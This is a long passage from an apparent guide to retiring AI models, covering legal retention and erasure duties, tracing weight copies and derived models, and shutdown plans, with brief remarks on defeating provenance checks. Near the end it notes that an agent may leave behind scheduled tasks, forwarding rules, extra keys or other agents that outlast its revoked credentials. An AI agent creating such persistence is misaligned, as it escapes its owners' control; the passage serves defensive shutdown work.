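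Authorities have so far rarely used these powers against generative AI. Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 over ChatGPT, but the Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls it the only final decision of its kind in Europe. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) opened an inquiry in 2025 into the social network X's use of Europeans' personal data to train generative AI (DPC, 2026).

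Orders to delete data have been more common in facial recognition. The French and Greek authorities ordered Clearview AI, which built its service from photos scraped off the web, to delete biometric data it had collected illegally, according to Financier Worldwide's *GDPR enforcement*. Those orders concerned data, and the power to have a large model erased seems real but is largely untested.

### Copyright claims against models

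US copyright law lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies and of the articles used to make them. In its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, The New York Times asked for such an order covering both the GPT models and the training sets. The best-known outcome in this area is a $1.5 billion settlement with authors in 2025, under which Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated books it had downloaded but did not have to destroy any model.

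Whether a court would go further depends partly on whether the weights count as a copy of the works. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised and could reproduce. The same month, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was not an infringing copy, because its weights did not store the pictures used in training. Neither court ordered a model destroyed. An owner facing a copyright claim should expect the claimant to ask for the model's destruction, and should preserve the model as evidence in the meantime.

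### Withdrawal and recall under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives regulators and providers ways to take a system out of circulation without destroying it. Article 3 defines *withdrawal* as any measure that aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. It defines *recall* as any measure that aims to return a system that deployers (the organisations that use it) already have to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use.

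A company that sells recruitment software through resellers withdraws the product by removing it from their catalogues, and recalls it by blocking the licences of employers who already run it. The company may keep the weights in either case, so a recall notice is not evidence that anyone has destroyed the model.

Article 20 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as those used for recruitment or credit scoring. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also tell the distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities, which is difficult if it has already erased the model.

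For general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, Article 93 lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is necessary and appropriate. A provider that refuses can face a fine. The Act's definitions of withdrawal and recall cover AI systems, not models, so it is unclear what recalling a model would involve. For a hosted model, closing access would probably be enough. For an open-weight model, the provider could do little more than take down its own download page.

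An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The position in December 2026 is:

| Rule | Who must act | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Request to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model (Article 93) | Provider, at the Commission's request | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system (Article 20) | Provider | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
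| Keep documentation and logs for a high-risk system (Articles 18 and 19) | Provider | From the same two dates |

A system already in service when the high-risk rules start generally comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. Many models retired in the next year will therefore never be subject to Article 20. Other laws may still apply. For example, a medical device that contains AI can be recalled under medical device rules. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models separately addresses the security of a withdrawn model's weights.

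### Records and evidence that the owner must keep

Once Article 18 applies, a provider must keep a high-risk system's documentation for ten years after placing it on the market or putting it into service. The documentation includes the technical description, the quality-management records and the declaration that the system meets EU requirements. A provider that retires the system seven years after that date must keep the documentation for three more years.

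Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs that the system generates automatically, if those logs are under its control. The provider must keep them for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. People can challenge some decisions years later, so a lender that deletes its logs after six months may have no record of the application and score it needs to defend itself.

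*Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) points out that neither article requires the provider to keep a working model. A company could keep ten years of documents about a model and erase the model itself on the day the model is retired.

A lawsuit can impose a wider duty. In the United States, a party must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee litigation, even if no court has ordered it to. A court may penalise a party that destroys evidence after that point. Automatic deletion is a common danger, because a cloud folder set to empty every ninety days will keep doing so unless somebody stops it.

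In May 2025, the judge handling evidence in the New York Times case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order applied even where users had asked for deletion or privacy law might have required it. According to Cyberwerksuite, a blog, OpenAI said that the order excluded its Enterprise product and developers who had arranged for OpenAI not to retain their data. The duty to preserve new logs ended that September. Model weights can also be evidence, for instance in a dispute about what a model memorised.

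The Everalbum settlement shows how a regulator can allow in advance for a conflict between duties to delete and duties to retain. The company could keep a model if another legal duty required it, including the rules on evidence in pending litigation, even though the settlement would otherwise have required the model's destruction. In that case, the company had to tell the FTC in detail what it was keeping and which duty prevented deletion. When that duty ended, it had thirty days to confirm under oath that it had destroyed the material.

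### Holding a disputed model in escrow

People may challenge a decision after the model behind it has been retired. Ku and Siddiqui report 22 model retirements at three providers. The median time from release to retirement was about 16 months, and 17 of the models lasted less than two years. Someone who needs a retired model should first check whether another host still offers it. For example, Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 on its own services on 19 February 2026, but the model had a later shutdown date on Google Cloud.

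A replacement model is poor evidence of how the retired model made decisions. In an experiment by Siddiqui, four open-weight models each approved or declined the same 50 cases three times. Ku later compared the results for pairs in which the hosting company, Groq, had recommended one model as a replacement for the other. When GPT-OSS 120B replaced Llama 3.3 70B, the most common decision changed in 19 of the 50 cases (38%), and 18 of those changes were from approval to refusal. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 52%.

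Random variation explains little of this, because the models rarely changed their decisions when they repeated a case. But the newer models had a longer answer limit and a different reasoning setting, which may have contributed. A second replacement changed 64% of decisions, though the older model in that pair had approved 49 of the 50 cases, so it was hardly distinguishing between them. The experiment cannot show how often replacements disagree in general, but it does show that a company cannot rerun a disputed case on the new model and present the answer as the old one's.

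A model's own explanations are also weak evidence. For the two Llama models, the wording of the reasons changed between repetitions in 40 of 100 combinations of model and case, usually without changing the decision. Different wording can express the same reason, but a logged explanation may not be the one the model would generate on another run.

Ku and Siddiqui distinguish between showing what was decided, the basis for the decision, and what the model would have decided if something had been different. Good records can establish the first two, but the third requires tests on the model. For cases where the model may not be available later, Ku and Siddiqui propose a preservation package, assembled partly when the decision is made. An owner can strengthen the package by testing the model on every open complaint before shutdown, but cannot anticipate every question a court will ask.

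Escrow would keep the model itself available. An independent organisation would hold a copy and release it, or run tests on it, only under agreed conditions such as a court order. Companies already use similar arrangements for source code. The copy could survive the owner's bankruptcy, and a manager who wanted to put the model back into service could not access it. The other side in a lawsuit would also have less reason to suspect the owner had altered the file.

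To let the holder reproduce a decision, the deposit would need to contain the weights, the software, the instructions given to the model, the steps that prepare its input, and any threshold that turns a score into a refusal. The owner should record a hash of each file, and the holder should check that the deposited system reproduces a sample of past decisions. If the holder waits until a lawsuit begins to check, nobody may be left who can supply a missing part.

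Placing a model in escrow creates another copy that could be stolen. For a small credit-scoring model, that risk is usually manageable and the benefit is large, so escrow makes sense where a decision can seriously affect someone. Escrow is much harder to justify for a leading general-purpose model, whose weights are worth far more to a thief than to most claimants. Customers that make important decisions with such a model rarely have the weights to deposit, so they should instead negotiate a promise that the provider will keep the exact version for a fixed period and run supervised tests if a court needs them.

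### A lender that must both erase and retain

The lender that withdrew its credit-scoring model had found that the model marked down applicants from certain districts. Suppose the lender operates in the EU and built the model from past customers' records. The GDPR requires it to erase most of those records because it no longer needs them. One former customer has also asked it to erase everything it holds about her. Meanwhile, a rejected applicant is suing, saying the model refused him because of his address.

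The lender should first suspend automatic deletion of anything that might be relevant to the case. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* recommends checking for unanswered requests and regulatory holds before erasing anything, and notes that other laws may require a company to keep financial records. The lender's lawyers can then sort the material.

| Material | While the case is open | After the case |
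|---|---|---|
| The model version that rejected the applicant, with its software and settings | Keep one sealed copy | Erase |
| The applicant's application, score and logs | Keep | Erase when any period for financial records ends |
| Training data | Keep what the claim puts in dispute, and erase the rest | Erase |
| Other versions and checkpoints | Keep only those needed to show how the bias arose | Erase |
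| The former customer's other data | Erase, apart from records the law requires | Erase the remaining records when their period ends |

The GDPR's right to erasure does not apply where data are necessary to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim. This exception would not let a lender keep its entire customer database because one applicant is suing, but it could cover much of the training data if the dispute is about how the model learned to treat certain districts. If the two sides disagree about what is relevant, the lender should ask the court before deleting the disputed data.

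The model version itself is the hardest item, because its weights may contain traces of the former customer's data. Removing those traces would alter the weights, and the lender could no longer show that the tested model was the one that made the decision. The lender should therefore keep the sealed copy unchanged, tell her that it is doing so and why, and erase her data everywhere else that the law allows. The EDPB lists financial data among the types of data whose use in a model may seriously affect people, so only people running tests for the case should have access to the sealed copy.

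Before the experts for both sides test how the address affects the score, they should run the model on the original application and check that it reproduces the logged score. If it doesn't, part of the old system is probably missing, and they would learn little from testing a different address.

A regulator might order the lender to erase the model before the experts have finished testing it. The lender should tell both the regulator and the court about the conflict at once, rather than decide which duty to ignore, and propose that an independent holder keep the copy until the tests are done. The Everalbum terms for material kept as evidence are a good basis for that proposal. The lender should also put the case's next review date in the file, because if the lawsuit settles quietly, a sealed copy can stay in storage for years after anyone needs it.

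## Finding every copy and everything that depends on the model

An owner should finish searching for copies before switching the system off, because a running system is easier to trace. It still receives requests, and the logs record who sent them.

### How one training run becomes hundreds of copies

Copies accumulate mainly because engineers protect their work. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes training a language model on 60 servers. The software saved 523 checkpoints in 55 days, mostly about two and a quarter hours apart, and each save wrote about 1.3 TB. In that time, data on the shared storage system grew from 450 TB to 963 TB, mainly because checkpoints piled up.

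One save can leave files in several places. Network storage is slow, so *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from training language models, advises writing to the machine's own drive first and copying to network storage in the background. It also warns that a program running in a container, a sealed-off software environment, can write to the container's local layer by mistake. The team then believes the file is on the network drive when it is only on one machine.

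Not every saved file is a working model. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a crash-recovery system that keeps frequent records of recent changes in the memory of the training machine and a neighbouring one, and sends full checkpoints to remote storage less often. The records are useless without the full checkpoint they build on, and they vanish when the machines lose power. Even a full checkpoint usually consists of many pieces, one for each processor, and nobody can run the model from a single piece.

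After training, engineers make versions for particular uses. A compressed version stores each weight less precisely so that it fits on cheaper hardware. A fine-tuned version has had further training, perhaps on legal documents, and is as large as the original. An *adapter* achieves much the same effect with a far smaller file. Training leaves each large matrix of base weights, *W*, unchanged and produces two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, which the software adds to it:

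*W*′ = *W* + *B* × *A*

If *W* has 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns, it contains 268 million numbers. If *B* is 16 columns wide and *A* is 16 rows deep, together they contain about 524,000 numbers, or 0.2% as many. The adapter cannot run without *W*, but an engineer can also save the sum, *W*′, which produces a complete fine-tuned model that does not need the base file.

In the table, "alone" means with ordinary inference software and suitable hardware.

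| Kind of copy | Where it usually is | Can it run alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoint | Shared storage and the training machines' own drives | Yes, with all its pieces |
| Compressed version | Model store, inference servers, laptops | Yes, on cheaper hardware |
| Fine-tuned version | Product teams' or customers' storage | Yes |
| Adapter | Beside the fine-tuned versions, often one per customer | No, it needs its base model |
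| Inference-server cache | Each server's local drive and memory | Yes |
| Regional replica | Data centres in other countries | Yes |
| Backup or snapshot | Backup service, tapes, the storage system itself | Yes, after someone restores it |
| Developer's copy | Workstations, test servers, personal cloud folders | Yes |
| Partner's copy | Another organisation's cloud or data centre | Yes |
| Evaluator's copy | A testing organisation's servers, if it received the weights | Yes |
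| Copy on a device in the field | Phones, vehicles, cameras | Yes, often without a network connection |

Caches and snapshots are easy to overlook because systems create them automatically. An inference server caches the weights on its own drive so it can restart quickly, and they stay there after the service stops. A snapshot preserves a storage system as it was at one moment, so a file deleted today is still in last week's snapshot.

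RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends storing weights on secure servers, not local devices, and restricting access by role. An owner that follows this advice will have fewer places to search, but should still check the machines of anyone who worked on the model before the rule existed.

The developer's search tools cannot reach some copies. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer, on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 model. For a copy like that, the developer has to rely on the partner's records.

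### Counting the copies of a 400-billion-parameter model

Suppose a developer retires a model with 400 billion parameters. The released weights take up 800 GB at two bytes per parameter. A checkpoint for resuming training takes up 14 bytes per parameter, or 5.6 TB, so 40 checkpoints take up 224 TB.

The 14 bytes come from the way training adjusts the weights. Two-byte weights make the arithmetic fast, but a two-byte number has only about three significant digits. Subtracting 0.0001 from a weight of 1 would leave it at 1, and many small corrections would be lost. The software therefore applies the corrections to a second copy of the weights, at four bytes each. The size of each correction comes from an optimiser, commonly one called Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight:

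*m* ← β₁*m* + (1 − β₁)*g*

*v* ← β₂*v* + (1 − β₂)*g*²

Here *g* is the gradient, which measures how the error would change if the weight changed, and β₁ and β₂ control how quickly older values fade. Adam adjusts the weight roughly in proportion to *m*/√*v*, so consistent gradients produce larger steps than erratic ones. Each average takes four bytes, so the total is 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per weight. *ZeRO* (2019), an early account of this memory use, also counts two bytes for the gradient, which is needed in memory during training but not in the checkpoint.

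The figure varies, so a developer should work out its own before searching for files of a certain size. The training software in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) doesn't save the two-byte weights, because it can rebuild them from the four-byte copy. Its checkpoints take up 12 bytes per parameter, or about 2 TB for a model with 166.7 billion parameters. The model in this example would need 4.8 TB. The compression method in *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cuts checkpoint size by more than half. Leaving out the two-byte weights doesn't make a checkpoint any safer, because a thief can rebuild them too.

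A training run may also save the model twice at the same point, in different forms. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a run that wrote 923 GB checkpoints for resuming training and separate sets of two-byte weights, about 225 GB each, for serving and evaluation.

The rest of the count depends on how the developer used the model. These numbers are invented but modest for a large service:

| Copies | Number | Size of each | Total |
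|---|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoints | 40 | 5.6 TB | 224 TB |
| Released weights in the main store | 1 | 0.8 TB | 0.8 TB |
| Compressed versions, at one byte and half a byte per parameter | 2 | 0.4 TB and 0.2 TB | 0.6 TB |
| Fine-tuned versions | 5 | 0.8 TB | 4 TB |
| Regional replicas | 3 | 0.8 TB | 2.4 TB |
| Inference-server caches | 120 | 0.8 TB | 96 TB |
| Copies with one partner and two evaluators | 3 | 0.8 TB | 2.4 TB |
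| Backups of the checkpoints and released weights | 41 | As above | 224.8 TB |
| **Total** | **215** | | **555 TB** |

Two hundred adapters of 1.6 GB each would add only 0.3 TB. The checkpoints and their backups take up about 80% of the storage, so a search for full disks will find them first. The smallest compressed version takes up 0.04%, but it is the easiest to carry away and needs the least hardware to run.

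### Searching for the files

The search usually starts with the asset register, the organisation's list of its equipment, software and data. ETSI's standard requires organisations to keep such an inventory, but the records may be out of date. *Decommissioning assets* (2025), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises checking that they are accurate. It also warns about *shadow IT*, which is anything staff use for work that isn't in the register. The contractor's forgotten cloud folder in the insurer example would be a typical case.

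The next step is to search by size, because model files are large and their size is predictable. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) used file sizes to confirm which checkpoints its developers had released. The parameter counts calculated from those sizes were within 0.004% of the published ones. A model is often split into dozens of files, so the search should add up the file sizes in each folder.

A hash can then confirm an exact match, but it won't reveal a changed copy. With the common SHA-256 hash, changing one bit of the file changes about half of the hash's 256 bits, in no predictable pattern. A compressed version therefore won't match. Neither will a file that someone has converted to another format or split differently, even if every weight is the same. Hashing each weight matrix separately can match converted or split files, but not compressed ones. Hashing all 555 TB would take more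 than six days at a read speed of 1 GB per second, so it makes sense to hash only files of a plausible size.

*Hard links* can cause mistakes at this stage. A hard link is another name for the same data on a disk, so deleting one name leaves the data available under the others. Engineers use hard links to avoid duplicating large files. FlashNext-RL's software, for example, wrote unchanging files once and linked them into every later set of weights.

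Access logs can help locate copies elsewhere. The owner lists every account that read the whole file, excludes the inference servers, and asks the remaining users what they did with it. Each answer may lead to another machine with its own log, but this search can miss copies. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a small Tamil language model trained on a rented machine, from which a second machine copied the newest checkpoint about every two hours. The final checkpoint reached the second machine at 07:48, the rented machine no longer existed by 07:51, and the checkpoint reached an archive at 08:02. The team had planned this carefully, but an investigator with only the rented machine's log would not have learned about the archive.

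A bill of materials can help the owner find versions of the model that have changed. In ordinary software, this is a list of components and licences. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) explains that an AI bill of materials also lists pretrained models, datasets, configuration files and training environments. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) proposes identifying the model in the bill by the SHA-256 hash of its file. If every fine-tuned version has a bill that names its parent, the owner can search the bills for the retired model to find its descendants.

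That only works if people fill in the bills. Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a measurement that found no documented parent for more than 60% of the site's models. A company's internal store may be better documented, but the informal copies that the owner needs to find are the most likely to lack a bill.

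### Recognising a changed copy

Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only slightly, so a derived model still resembles its parent number by number. modelDNA, the tool that Bin Adil and Aamir built, samples weights from the same positions in two models and calculates their cosine similarity:

similarity = (*x* · *y*) / (|*x*| × |*y*|)

*x* and *y* are the two lists of sampled weights. The result is 1 if the lists are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A copy of the model Mistral 7B, compressed to about four bits per weight, scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool combines this score with three other measurements. It takes about two minutes on an ordinary computer for a model of that size.

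In a small test on models with well-documented origins, modelDNA identified the right parent for all 13 derived models and reported no false matches in 107 unrelated pairs. The developers assessed two difficult cases separately. The tool gave no verdict on a model in a compressed format that it couldn't fully read, although it ranked the true parent first. It found no match for a model that had been expanded from 32 layers to 48. Someone who deliberately rearranges the weights can defeat three of the tool's four measurements, and none of the four can detect a distilled model, because it shares no weights with the model it was distilled from.

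The tool reports a match only at a probability of 90% or more, because its developers consider a false accusation the worst error. For an owner searching its own servers, a missed copy is worse than a false alarm, which takes perhaps an hour to check. The owner should therefore also examine results between 50% and 90% and expect some false alarms, since one unrelated pair in the test scored 66%.

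A merged model has several parents, so a test that identifies only the closest one may miss the retired model. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a statistical test to find all the parents.

Other tests compare the numbers that models compute internally as they process the same text. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, found that these tests can be misleading. They tried an earlier one, REEF, on 14 models from seven families. REEF treats models as unrelated if they score below 0.5, but every unrelated pair scored above that, and the average was 0.72. Even after they corrected a statistical bias, Qwen3-1.7B scored higher with a model from another family (0.685) than with its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

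Tang and colleagues' alternative, TrFP, compares models by how their internal numbers change from layer to layer. In their experiments it reliably separated related from unrelated models, even after fine-tuning, compression and merging. Each fingerprint is smaller than 0.3 megabytes, so an owner can make one before erasing a model and keep it to check a suspicious file years later.

If the suspect model runs on someone else's server, the owner can test only its outputs. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the fact that language models memorize examples from late in training better than early ones. They measure the probability the suspect model assigns to each of the original model's training examples, and check whether it is higher for examples that came later in the original's training. An unrelated model should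 show no such pattern. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned models, and for all but six, the chance of so strong a pattern arising by accident was around one in 100 million or less.

This test needs only a random sample of the training examples in their original order, but a thorough decommissioning might delete them all. An owner worried about theft should therefore keep a sample if the law allows. *Stemma* (2026) instead reduces a model's answers to a fixed set of choices and checks whether the suspect model has inherited the original's pattern of choosing.

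### Mapping what depends on the model

The owner also has to find whatever will fail when the model stops. The effects can be wider than they look. In the NCSC's example, removing a temperature controller could make every digital device in the room overheat.

At the hospital, for example, the emergency department's software requests a score from the triage classifier for each patient who arrives. Every night, a scheduled job copies the day's scores into a planning database, and another model uses that database to forecast how many beds the wards will need. The nurses have a written procedure for seeing patients in order of their scores.

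If the hospital switches the classifier off without warning, the software displays an error and somebody reports it within minutes. The other effects are harder to notice. The nightly job writes blanks, the forecasting model treats them as zeros, and the wards prepare for a week with no urgent cases. A patient without a score may go to the bottom of the nurses' list.

Request logs show which programs call the classifier directly, provided the logs cover a long enough period. A month of logs will miss a report that runs once a quarter. Even longer logs will miss the forecasting model, because it reads the database and never contacts the classifier. To find it, the hospital has to list every place that receives the scores and check who reads each one. Searching code and settings for the model's name and network address should reveal jobs that have not run yet. Procedures rarely appear in logs,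 so someone has to ask the staff what they do with the scores and what they would do without them.

Some models, such as adapters, need the retired model every time they run, while others needed it only during development. *Reversible Foundations* describes how developers grew a 2-billion-parameter model into one with 5 billion, then used that to make one with 9 billion, and finally one with 120 billion. The largest would still work if the developers erased the other three, but they could no longer repeat or study the earlier steps. The map should record both kinds of dependency, because an order to destroy derived models could apply to the whole family.

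The NCSC also points out that retiring a production server makes its test server redundant. For an AI system, the test server probably holds another copy of the weights.

### What a finished inventory looks like

A finished inventory has an entry for every copy and every dependency. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) includes a model's parameter count, storage size, software dependencies and hosting platform among its suggested fields. Decommissioning also requires each copy's location, the person responsible for it, the evidence that identifies it, and the decision about its future. A few entries for the 400-billion-parameter model might look like this:

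| Copy | Location | Person responsible | Evidence | Needs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released weights | Main model store | Head of infrastructure | Hash matches the release | Nothing else | Archive |
| Half-byte version | Developer's workstation | The developer | Similarity test against the release | Nothing else | Erase |
| Adapter for an insurer | Customer storage | Account manager | Bill of materials names the parent | Released weights | Erase |
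| Checkpoint backups | Backup service | Backup administrator | Backup catalogue | Nothing else | Erase |
| Partner's copy | Partner's data centre | Named contact at the partner | Partner's written statement | Nothing else | Ask the partner to erase |

Each entry should also list the date someone last checked it and any legal duty to keep the copy. A dependency's entry should name the replacement, or the person who has agreed to do without one.

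Several signs suggest that an inventory is incomplete:

- It lists only official storage, with no laptops, test servers or caches.
- The service ran a compressed version that isn't on the list.
- An account read the whole weights file, but no entry explains why.
- An adapter is listed without its base model.
- Requests arrive from a program that nobody recognises.
- The storage figures don't add up.

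The 55-day training run shows how to check the last of these. It saved 523 checkpoints of 1.3 TB each, about 680 TB in total, but the storage system's contents grew by only about 513 TB. Someone probably deleted older files. An owner in that position should look for the deletion records, because someone could also have moved the missing checkpoints to another system.

Two independent searches give a rough estimate of how many copies remain hidden. If the first finds *a* copies, the second finds *b*, and *c* copies appear in both, the total is approximately:

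*N* ≈ *a* × *b* / *c*

Suppose a search by file size finds 180 copies, a search through access logs finds 150, and 135 are in both. The estimated total is 200. Together the searches have found 195 different copies, so about five are probably still missing. The true number may be higher, because both searches are likely to miss a copy on an unplugged drive or an unregistered cloud account.

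## Switching the system off so that it stays off

An owner can stop a model with one command, but other software may start it again, as happened with the water company's ordering model. To keep the model off, the owner also has to deal with everything around it, which the inventory lists.

### A shutdown plan

Unless the model is causing harm, the owner should begin with the steps it can easily reverse. Suppose the insurer that uses a model to draft replies to customers' letters decides to retire it. The plan might look like this:

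| When | Action | Go on only if |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days before | Tell every known user the date and the replacement | Someone has acknowledged each notice |
| 60 days before | Users test the replacement and begin to move | Each team has a date for moving |
| 30 days before | Turn the model off for an hour, several times | The owner has identified every caller whose requests failed |
| 14 days before | Turn it off for a whole day, including a month-end if possible | Staff could work without it |
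| Final day | Stop new requests, finish the work in progress, then stop the model and whatever restarts it | No server reports that the model is loaded |
| Same day | Revoke keys, service accounts and agents' permissions | Each old credential fails when someone tries it |
| Following week | Remove the routes to the model, but keep its names reserved | No working program still needs the routes |
| Following year | Record calls to the old address | Someone has explained each caller |

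If the model is causing harm, the owner should cut it off first and warn people afterwards. Providers keep this option too. OpenAI, for example, can shorten its normal notice periods for safety or compliance reasons.

The NCSC advises having the replacement in place and working before doing anything irreversible, and testing at least the main parts of the plan for restoring the old system. That plan should cover what to reinstall and where it is stored, whom to notify, how to confirm that the recovery worked, and how to protect critical functions if recovery takes longer than expected. For the insurer, protecting critical functions might mean having enough staff to answer urgent letters by hand.

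### Giving notice and moving users

A notice is useful only if it reaches someone who can change the program that calls the model. Anthropic emails customers with active deployments on its own API, but tells those on cloud platforms to check which retirement date applies to them. Amazon and Google set their own dates for some of the Claude models they host. A single provider can have several dates for the same model. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept it in the API, and business customers could use it in their custom chatbots until 3 April. A notice should therefore name the product and the platform as well as the model.

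Anthropic's customers can download a file that breaks down their usage by model and by *API key*, the secret string a program sends to identify its account. If ten programs share a key, the owner can see that at least one of them still uses the old model but can't tell which. An owner should give each program its own key long before the model is retired, while there is time to do it carefully. OpenAI's machine-readable model list includes an optional shutdown date, so a customer can write a program that checks the list every day and raises an alert.

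Closing the model to new users before closing it to existing ones also helps, because otherwise new dependencies appear while the old ones are being removed. OpenAI is ending its self-service fine-tuning this way. In May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never used the service, and in July it excluded those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027 and can keep using the resulting models until OpenAI retires the base models.

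Before switching models, users should run the same representative requests on both. OpenAI suggests comparing the outputs, speed and cost. Where the model makes decisions about people, the team should also count how many decisions change and examine those cases, because two models with similar average accuracy can still reach different decisions about many individuals.

### Refusing late requests or rerouting them

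The major providers handle a request that arrives after the end date differently. In December 2026, the practices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compare as follows:

| Provider | Notice | A request after the end date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Fails with a "not found" error |
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants and image models, but perhaps only two weeks for previews | Fails, although some developers may be able to buy continued access |
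| Google (Gemini API) | Varies: 103 days for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 29 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fails for some models and goes to a newer model for others |

Anthropic keeps close to its minimum notice period. On 23 November 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, 60 days later. OpenAI gave the full six months' notice for GPT-5 but only three months for GPT-4.1 and the last dated copies of GPT-4o, which seems shorter than its policy allows. Because OpenAI also offers continued access, a model it lists as shut down could still be running for a paying customer.

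Google's rerouting can be sudden. On 8 October 2026, Google announced that it was automatically sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, then eight weeks old, to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Since 1 December, it has also sent requests for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash and those for Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to the copy of its release notes in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Customers pay the newer models' prices. On Google's cloud platform, however, requests for a retired model typically fail, according to Google.

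Failed requests may stop the service that depends on them at a bad moment, but somebody usually finds out, whereas a service may keep running with changed behaviour if a newer model answers instead. In the lending experiment by Ku and Siddiqui, replacing one model with another changed 38% of the decisions. A bank whose requests were rerouted could make different decisions from one day to the next without anyone having approved the new model.

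Rerouting doesn't guarantee continuity either. Google warned that the replacements for the Gemini 2.5 models no longer accept some of the old settings, so programs that rely on those settings may still break. From 15 December, Google will also send requests for Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon. The price per token (a short piece of text) is the same, but Carbon can use more tokens on complex tasks, so answers may cost more and take longer.

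A customer may not know far in advance which model will replace the one it uses. In June 2026, Google's *Gemini deprecations* recommended Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the replacement for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company that tested the recommended replacement that summer tested a different model from the one that now receives its requests. *Gemini deprecations* also defines a shutdown as turning a model off completely and removing its address, but when Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview in March, it redirected the old name to a newer version.

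An owner retiring its own model should let requests that arrive after shutdown fail if the model makes decisions about people, money or machinery. Rerouting them to another model is reasonable for low-risk uses such as summarising meeting notes. Even then, each response should identify the model that produced it, and the owner should set a date for ending the arrangement. Otherwise programs that depend on the old model may keep using its name for years without the owner noticing.

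### Short outages to find forgotten users

Even a careful inventory misses some users. The owner can find many of them by turning the model off briefly and seeing what fails. If a monthly report depends on the model, it is much better to find out while someone can restore the model within a minute than after the weights are deleted.

Timing determines which users an outage reveals. If a job calls the model once a day at an unknown time, an outage of *t* hours has a chance of about *t*/24 of affecting it. A one-hour outage would catch the job about 4% of the time. Ten such outages at random times would catch it with probability:

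1 − (1 − 1/24)¹⁰ ≈ 35%

A trial outage lasting a full day would be certain to reveal a daily job that depends on the system. Finding a quarterly report that depends on it requires an outage on the day the report runs, or a search of the code that produces the report.

Many programs automatically retry failed requests. One that retries for ten minutes will succeed once a five-minute outage ends, so nobody will complain. The owner should therefore check the log of refused requests after each outage. The error message should give the retirement date and a contact for whoever investigates the failure.

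An unannounced outage of some systems would be dangerous. A hospital, for example, should not test its triage classifier by turning it off without warning during a busy shift. It could first have nurses rank patients without seeing the scores while a colleague compares their rankings with the classifier's. It could then turn the classifier off at a quiet hour, with extra staff present and someone ready to restore it.

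### The final cut and the credentials

On the final day, the owner stops accepting new requests but lets the system finish the work it has started, up to a time limit. Killing the program in the middle of a task could leave an order placed but not recorded.

Then the owner stops the model on every server, along with anything that might restart it. Large services often run on software that keeps a set number of copies going and replaces any copy an engineer stops. The engineer has to set that number to zero or delete the instruction. Scheduled jobs and start-up scripts that could restart the model also have to be disabled or deleted. Rebooting a server and checking that the model stays off is an easy test, and it would have exposed the water company's mistake.

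Closing the accounts is just as important. The keys that callers used to reach the model are usually easy to find because they appear in the request logs. The credentials that the system used to reach other systems are harder to find. Many belong to *service accounts*, which are accounts for programs rather than people. An agent, meaning a model that takes actions through other software, may also have permission to read a mailbox, change code or buy things. That permission is often stored in another organisation's system and stays valid after the agent stops. Anyone who finds the credential can use it without the model.

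For each credential, the owner should:

1. List what it gives access to and which other programs use it.
2. Give those programs new credentials.
3. Revoke the old one.
4. Try to use it, and confirm that it fails.

The last step may need repeating because some services accept temporary credentials until they expire, without checking whether the account behind them still exists. Access can therefore continue for an hour or more after someone closes the account.

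An agent may also have set up things that keep working after the owner revokes its key, such as a scheduled task, an email forwarding rule, a second key or another agent. The owner should search the agent's logs for anything it created, and check the list of keys and accounts in each system it could change.

### Old addresses and late calls

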